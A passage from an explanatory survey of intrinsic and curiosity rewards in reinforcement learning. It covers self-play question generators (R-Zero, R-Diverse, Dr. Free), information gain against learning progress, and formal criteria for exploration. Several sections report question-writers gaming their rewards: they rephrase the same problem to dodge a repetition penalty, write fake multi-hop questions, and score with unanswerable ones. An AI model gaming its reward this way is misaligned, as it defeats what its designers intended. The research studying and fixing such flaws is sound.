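$$1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5\rvert .$$

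The reward is 1 when five of ten answers match, 0.6 when seven match and 0 when all ten match. The solver then trains on questions with between three and seven matching answers, treating the majority answer as correct.

The program groups questions in the same batch if their wording overlaps heavily, as measured by a standard score called BLEU. The repetition penalty for each question is its group's share of the batch, so a question in a group of 32 out of 128 loses 0.25. Without the penalty, a 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 45.8% on maths tests instead of 49.1%.

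Even with the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter solver improved for only three rounds and then got worse, and smaller solvers peaked earlier. One reason may be that the solver's majority answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. In a sample checked against GPT-4o's answers, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

Wrong majority answers can't be the full explanation, though. In a separate check, the smallest solver started getting worse when 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter solver was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may also lose diversity when they train only on data they generated themselves.

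### The same problem in different words

Two questions can share few words but require the same calculation. An example is "A farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in total. How many rabbits are there?" and "A car park has 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels in total. How many cars are there?" Both require solving $x + y = 35$ and $2x + 4y = 94$, and the answer to both is 12.

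*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of questions like this to explain how R-Zero's question-writer can avoid the repetition penalty. The penalty compares wording, so it treats the two questions as different. It also covers only the current batch, just as an episodic count covers only the current episode, so the question-writer can return to chickens and rabbits in the next batch.

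Li and colleagues measured such reuse by having GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. As R-Zero's training went on, its repetition penalty fell, yet the share of questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to count questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The same rules applied throughout, so they are less likely to explain the increase.

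Li and colleagues made two main changes. First, another language model translates each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral names such as $x$ and $y$ in place of rabbits or cars, so that the penalty compares programs instead of wording. Second, the system stores the programs from all earlier rounds and compares each new one with them. The penalty is half of any amount by which the new program's similarity to its closest predecessor exceeds 0.5, plus half of any amount by which its average similarity to all predecessors exceeds 0.25. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.35 would give a penalty of $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The solver also trains on old questions, which make up 30% of its training data, so that it can still answer them.

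With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% over training. The 4-billion-parameter solver kept improving for five rounds, reaching an average of 52.6% on the maths tests. R-Zero's solver had fallen to 42.9% by then, about where it started. The new system scored 49.6% without the memory, and 50.5% with the memory but without the comparison of programs. Li and colleagues note that their approach may not work for subjects where a program can't easily represent the solution.

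Neither version of the penalty checks whether a question makes sense. Li and colleagues give five number-theory questions as examples of increasing difficulty, and at least two have no answer. The first asks for a number $n$ such that $n^2$ has twice as many divisors as $n$, but a square always has an odd number of divisors. The last defines a "super-divisible" number by a condition that must hold for every divisor, but no number satisfies it for the divisor 1. Questions like these can still earn the full reward if half of the solver's attempts happen to give the same wrong number.

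An unanswerable question is then much like a noisy TV for the question-writer. Rewarding the writer for the solver's improvement might help, since practising unanswerable questions should rarely make the solver better. CPMobius (2026), which He and colleagues mention, rewards its question-writer according to changes in the solver's performance.

### Questions that only look difficult

Some models write questions for agents that search for information. A *multi-hop* question should require combining facts from several documents, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. Dr. Zero, an earlier system, rewards its question-writer based on how difficult the questions are for the solver.

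*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checked the questions that Dr. Zero produced with two different models. The question-writer had produced more than 80% of the supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and the answers to most questions were already in the passage it started from. The difficulty reward depends only on whether the solver succeeds, so it can't detect this shortcut.

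Qian and colleagues rewarded a form of information gain instead of difficulty. Their system first picks a chain of linked facts from a database, along with a passage about each fact, and the question-writer turns the chain into a question. A frozen model then estimates the probability of the correct answer given all the passages, and again given each of several shortcuts: no passages, the first passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage by itself. The reward depends on how much higher the log-probability is with all the passages than with the best shortcut.

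Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8 given all the passages. If its probability is 0.2 with the best shortcut, the gain is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which a formula that limits very large gains reduces to a reward of about 1.3. If its probability is also 0.8 given one passage alone, the information reward is zero, however hard the solver finds the question.

Across five models, this raised average accuracy on multi-hop tests by 1.7 to 9.5 points over Dr. Zero. It also made each training update of the question-writer at least seven times faster, because the solver no longer has to attempt every question. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward, since starting from a chain of linked facts already makes a real multi-hop question more likely.

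## Is there an intrinsic reward whose best policy is to explore?

Expected information gain comes closest to being such a reward. If an agent considers finitely many possible worlds, gives each some probability, and values information equally whenever it arrives, no other policy can learn everything its best policy learns plus something more. But real agents have to estimate their information gain, and even a correct reward can lead them to seek useless facts. The main alternative, learning progress, is easier to estimate but has weaker guarantees.

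### Information gain

Caron and colleagues trace information gain to a 1956 paper by Lindley, who measured how informative an experiment is by how much it reduces entropy. Information gain differs from surprise, as tossing a coin of unknown bias shows. If every bias seems equally likely, the first toss gives an expected 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next gives only 0.007 bits. Its result is still as hard to predict as the first, so a reward for surprise would still be about 1 bit.

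In a deterministic world this difference disappears, because only ignorance can make an observation surprising. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world, with no reward from a teacher. Early agents of this kind sought entropy, so they were vulnerable to noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced entropy with information gain in 2013.

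*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compares an information-seeking agent with two entropy-seeking agents on a 10 × 10 grid. The information-seeking agent explored more effectively when the environment was random. Its lead was considerable when the agents used a loosely constrained model of the grid, but small when they used a narrower one. Once the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, it wandered at random.

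How well the reward works depends on the agent's model. An agent that treats every random picture on a TV as a separate fact will calculate a large information gain for each one. Approximations can cause a similar error. Many agents train several networks and treat their disagreement as reducible uncertainty, but networks with limited training may also disagree about noise. This may be why coverage fell so much with the disagreement reward in the noisy car-driving test described earlier.

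### Learning progress

Schmidhuber, and later Oudeyer and Kaplan, proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions. If $E_{\text{old}}$ is its average error on some activity a while ago and $E_{\text{new}}$ is its average error now, the reward is

$$r = E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}} .$$

The agent's error stays low on a mastered activity and high on an unlearnable one. Neither earns any reward, so the agent should choose activities at which it is getting better.

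*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that practises whichever goals currently bring the most progress. Its surroundings contain two joysticks, a toy crane, a ball and some distractors that it cannot control. The robot first practises moving its hand and happens to push a joystick. While practising with the joystick, it finds that the crane moves, and the crane can push the ball. The robot learned to move the ball within a few hours, whereas random movements would have taken prohibitively long to move it even once.

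People may choose in a similar way. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants move freely between noisy but learnable sequences of events. Participants were more likely to stay with a sequence while they were making more progress on it. Expected progress and novelty both influenced which sequence they chose next.

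However, an agent has to estimate progress from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it compares its error rate over the last 20 attempts with the rate over the 20 before. On coin-toss questions its true error rate is always 50%, but luck makes the two measurements differ by an average of 12.5 percentage points. For a skill whose true error rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, the average difference is about 7.5 points. A reward for the size of the change, in either direction, would therefore favour the coin tosses. Rewarding only improvements doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is still rewarded for lucky streaks and isn't penalised for unlucky ones.

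If the reward counts both rises and falls, the errors cancel on average, but individual rewards are still noisy. Comparing longer stretches of attempts reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many attempts, and by then the agent may have finished learning the skill.

### Choosing which words to ask about

*Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants* (Breiss, Ross et al., 2024) tests information gain on a learner that chooses its own items. Phonotactics is the set of rules for which sounds can follow one another in a language. English speakers find "blick" a more acceptable word than "bnick". The learner makes up a word, asks a simulated speaker whether it is acceptable, and updates its beliefs about 512 possible rules.

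One version of the learner picks the word whose answer is most uncertain, a method known as *label entropy*. Another picks the word with the highest expected information gain about the rules. Each chooses from about 100 random candidates for each question and asks 150 questions. The score is how well the learner separates acceptable from unacceptable test words, averaged over all 150 steps, so faster learning scores higher.

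| How the learner chooses | Settings tuned on other languages | Settings tuned on the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Label entropy | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| Random words | 0.940 | 0.958 |

These are medians over ten runs, and information gain was not significantly better than random words in either test.

The two methods probably scored alike because each possible set of rules gives a definite yes or no for every word, and the learner assumes that every answer has the same chance of being wrong. Information gain is the total uncertainty about an answer minus the part that learning can't remove. Here that part is equal for all words, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, and an exact Bayesian learner would choose the same words by either method. Any difference between the methods must come from the approximations, the separately tuned settings or chance.

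The methods would differ if the speaker had no firm view about some words. If the speaker answers yes or no at random, the label entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, but the information gain is zero. A learner using label entropy would keep asking about such words.

### What it means to explore more

Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent that perfectly maximised an intrinsic reward would explore well. Answering this requires a definition of exploration that does not rely on any reward, so they compare two policies by whether the history collected under one could substitute for the history collected under the other.

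More precisely, imagine a program that receives the history from policy A and tries to produce a convincing history from policy B. It may use random numbers, but nobody tells it which possible world is the real one. Its error is

$$\delta = \inf_G \sup_Q \; d\big(G(\text{A's history in } Q),\ \text{B's history in } Q\big).$$

Here $G$ is the program, $Q$ is a possible world, and $d$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The formula gives the smallest worst-case error any program can achieve across the possible worlds. Policy A explores at least as much as B if, for every finite length of B's history, running A for long enough makes this error as small as we like. If B does not also explore at least as much as A, then A *strictly dominates* B.

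The main example is a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a moment the agent can't predict, or never ring. The agent first makes a permanent choice between *inspection* and *play*. If it chooses inspection, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays blank. If it chooses play, it isn't told this, but the display keeps showing digits and colours. The colours are random, the digits depend on which button the agent presses, and the agent already knows the rule for both. In either mode, the agent hears the alarm if it rings.

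A program can convert an inspecting agent's history into a playing agent's by deleting the answer, copying the alarm signals and generating the display from the known rule. It can't do the reverse, because an alarm that has been silent for a thousand steps might still ring later, so the program can only guess the missing answer, with an error of 1/2. Inspection therefore strictly dominates play.

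### Why the count bonus skips the inspection

Viteri and colleagues prove that a standard count bonus leads to the wrong choice. The machine has four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3, and the $n$-th sighting of a label earns $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total for $n$ sightings of one label lies between $2\sqrt{n+1}-2$ and $2\sqrt n$. Because the bonus shrinks with repetition, the same number of sightings earns more when spread over several labels. For example, 64 sightings of one label earn 14.6, while 32 sightings of each of two labels earn 19.9.

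After inspection, almost every label the agent sees is 0. Only the first answer and a single ring of the alarm can have other labels, and each earns at most 1. An agent that inspects therefore earns at most $2\sqrt H + 2$ over $H$ steps, which is 18 when $H = 64$.

An agent in play mode can press a button that makes the display show 2 or 3 each time. In 64 steps it gets 32 such readings and at least 30 zeros from the silent alarm. Even if all 32 readings happened to be the same, it would earn at least

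$$(2\sqrt{33}-2) + (2\sqrt{31}-2) \approx 18.6 .$$

Over 10,000 steps, the limits are 202 for inspection and 279 for play. So for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. Even a policy that inspects only occasionally loses reward each time it does.

The proof covers only one way of counting. A program that ignored the display would not favour play for this reason, but its designer would have to know that the display was uninformative.

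Several other rewards fail too. With any discount factor between 0 and 1, every best policy skips the inspection when the reward is surprise or *empowerment*, the agent's influence over what it observes. An empowerment-seeking agent keeps the display on because the buttons still change the digits in play mode. In a separate three-state example, an agent rewarded for visiting states evenly always prefers a random move to an informative one.

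### Four bits at once or three in stages

Rewards for changes in belief all favour inspection in the alarm example when the agent discounts, but some fail in the earlier four-bit example. There, the world is one of 16 equally likely strings. One action reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only the first three, one per step.

Suppose an agent's reward is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities, and it learns the whole string at once. The probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The probabilities of the other fifteen worlds each fall from 1/16 to 0, which together adds another 15/16, so the agent receives a total of 1.875.

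When the agent learns only the first bit, the probabilities of eight worlds double from 1/16 to 1/8, and those of the other eight fall to 0. Each group contributes 1/2, so the reward is 1. Learning the second bit leaves four worlds, each with a probability of 1/4, and the reward is 1 again. Learning the third bit adds another 1, for a total of 3, although two worlds remain possible. A single update can give a reward of at most 2, however much the agent learns, so the agent can earn more by learning in stages.

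| Reward for changes in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in the square root of probability | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.875 | 3 |

Information gain ranks the actions correctly because its expected total, like that of the squared changes, depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end. The totals for the last two rewards also depend on the beliefs in between, and they favour the stages for any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

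### When information gain can fail

Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy explores strictly better than another, it has a higher total expected information gain, without discounting, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and each has nonzero probability. If some policy can explore completely, the policies that maximise information gain are exactly those that explore completely.

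The number of worlds matters because information gain is an average over worlds, whereas the criterion depends on the worst one. Suppose there are 100 worlds, each with a probability of 1%. If the average error is 0.0001, the error in any one world is at most 0.01. With infinitely many worlds, the probabilities can become arbitrarily small, so the average error can be small even if the error in an unlikely world is large.

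This happens in the alarm example. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. An inspecting agent gains 1 bit immediately and the other by waiting. A playing agent also gains 2 bits in the long run. After ten silent readings, for example, it assigns only a 0.1% probability to the alarm ringing later. The two policies therefore tie over an endless run without discounting.

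This tie is a problem only for a designer who needs a reliable answer in every possible world, including the unlikely ones. For other designers, an agent that is 99.9% sure, and usually right, may be good enough. Viteri and colleagues prove that when one policy explores at least as much as another and both have the same finite information total, each history can substitute for the other on average over the prior.

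Discounting breaks the tie in favour of inspection, as does a deadline, but discounting can also make the agent impatient. Suppose one action reveals one bit now and nothing more, while another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first action is worth 1 and the second $2 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.73$, so the agent takes the single bit, although it would have learned more by waiting.

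### Compression as learning progress

Schmidhuber's version of learning progress rewards an agent when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. Viteri and colleagues show that this reward can fail to distinguish a fact about the world from a random event. In their example, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact as a 0 or a 1, and the other tosses a coin. After the first press, the machine repeats the same digit forever.

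Both buttons produce equally regular histories, and the compressor has no information about which button is which, so its rewards stay the same if we swap the buttons. Suppose a policy maximises the total reward and presses a particular button first. If we wire the machine so that this button tosses the coin, the policy still earns the highest possible reward, but the agent never learns the fact.

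This result is weaker than the one for the count bonus because it shows that at least one of the best policies fails for one of the two wirings, not that all of them do. It also does not show what would happen if the compressor were given the machine's wiring. Information gain avoids the problem in this example only because it is calculated with the wiring known.

### A score that rewards every improvement

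To cover every set of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from their criterion. They list short experiments that an agent could have carried out from the start. For each experiment $j$, they find the smallest error $\ell_j$ with which the policy's history could eventually reproduce it. The score is

$$J = 1 - \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j ,$$

where the positive weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The list is infinite, but it can approximate every finite experiment as closely as necessary. If one policy strictly dominates another, at least one of its errors is lower and none is higher, so its score is higher. In the alarm example, if the inspection has a weight of 0.1, skipping it costs at least 0.05.

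Some environments cannot be fully explored, whatever the score. Suppose an agent's first action lets it read one of two unknown bits, and it can never read the other. No policy learns both, so the weights determine which bit the agent should prefer.

No program can calculate the score for every policy either. Suppose an agent can either wait or reveal an unknown bit. It waits while running some computer program, and reveals the bit only if that program stops. If the program stops, even after a billion years, the agent's score equals that of an agent that revealed the bit at once, because the criterion allows unlimited time. If the program never stops, the score is lower. We could therefore use a method for calculating any policy's score to any accuracy to determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. The same argument applies to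 the undiscounted total of information gain, which would be 1 bit if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't.

Viteri and colleagues therefore tested simpler versions over a few steps, using 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds, some with noisy sensors and some generated at random. One version minimised the average error in reproducing 128 three-step experiments, and another minimised the largest error. On the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments, the average-error version beat the squared-change reward in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two.

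They also gave the agents more steps and checked in how many sets each agent's history could reproduce six fixed three-step histories, with an error of at most 0.02 in every world:

| What the agent optimises | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reproduction error | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Average reproduction error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Squared changes in probability | 1 | 6 | 10 |
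| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The new versions were ahead at five steps but not at four. Both tests also favour them somewhat, because these versions optimise for reproducing experiments. An earlier benchmark scored agents on how well they answered yes/no questions about which world was real. On that benchmark, a related version had no wins, five ties and five losses against the squared-change reward. Viteri and colleagues also chose how to present the 22 sets after seeing the results, and they do not claim that their score is better in general.

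### Curiosity rewards in simulated mazes

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in randomly generated mazes, most of them with 100 locations. Some locations were easy to enter but hard to leave, some had exits to many others, and some moved the agent at random. Across 135 types of maze, information gain was on average the best reward for finding every location and for learning an accurate map. Novelty was best for visiting all locations equally often.

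Agents rewarded for surprise spent much of their time in the random room. Agents rewarded for information gain left it, but once they knew the maze they wandered aimlessly, so their visits became uneven, which matters if the maze can change. Gruaz and colleagues also added a task reward late in the run. Novelty-seeking agents found it fastest if they weren't given its location, while information-seeking agents reached it fastest if they were, because they had better maps. An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures of exploration.

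Agents rewarded for empowerment, a measure of their control over what happens next, returned to familiar places. They did not know what their actions would do in unexplored areas, so they estimated that they would have little control there. This version of empowerment therefore had a similar effect to a certainty reward, although empowerment does not reward certainty itself. After Gruaz and colleagues gave the agents a correct map, the agents moved to the room with the most exits.

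All these agents had perfect memories and kept exact tables of where each action had led. The results therefore show what the rewards encourage when agents can calculate them well, and may not apply to agents with neural networks.

### Finding the best policy, and finding useless facts

A reward whose best policy explores well helps only if the agent can find something close to that policy. The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 128 plans for three steps, 32,768 for four and about 2 billion for five. Agents in larger environments therefore have to use shortcuts, such as considering only the next observation. An agent with that shortcut might never pick up a key that opens a room full of new information, because picking up the key reveals nothing new.

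Information gain also doesn't measure whether a fact is useful. Memorising a random ten-digit number gives 33 bits, while learning which of two doors leads out of a burning building gives 1. Unlike noise, a directory of such numbers can be learned completely, so an agent rewarded only for information could spend a very long time reading it. Viteri and colleagues cite Rayhawk's related objection to compression progress. A compressor with limited computing power gains a lot by obtaining the seed of a pseudo-random sequence, because it can then describe the whole sequence briefly, even if the sequence is of no interest.

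The designer can give more weight to the facts that matter, or add a task reward, as Kong and colleagues did for their question-asking agents. But this requires knowing which facts matter, and designers often use intrinsic rewards because they don't know.

Thorough exploration can also be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. They show that, under a further assumption, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. It has to keep trying actions with unknown consequences to be sure it has not missed something better, and some of those consequences may be irreversible.

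An agent that seeks information has some reason to be careful, since it can learn little after it is destroyed. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But this protects an agent only from traps it can foresee from its existing beliefs.
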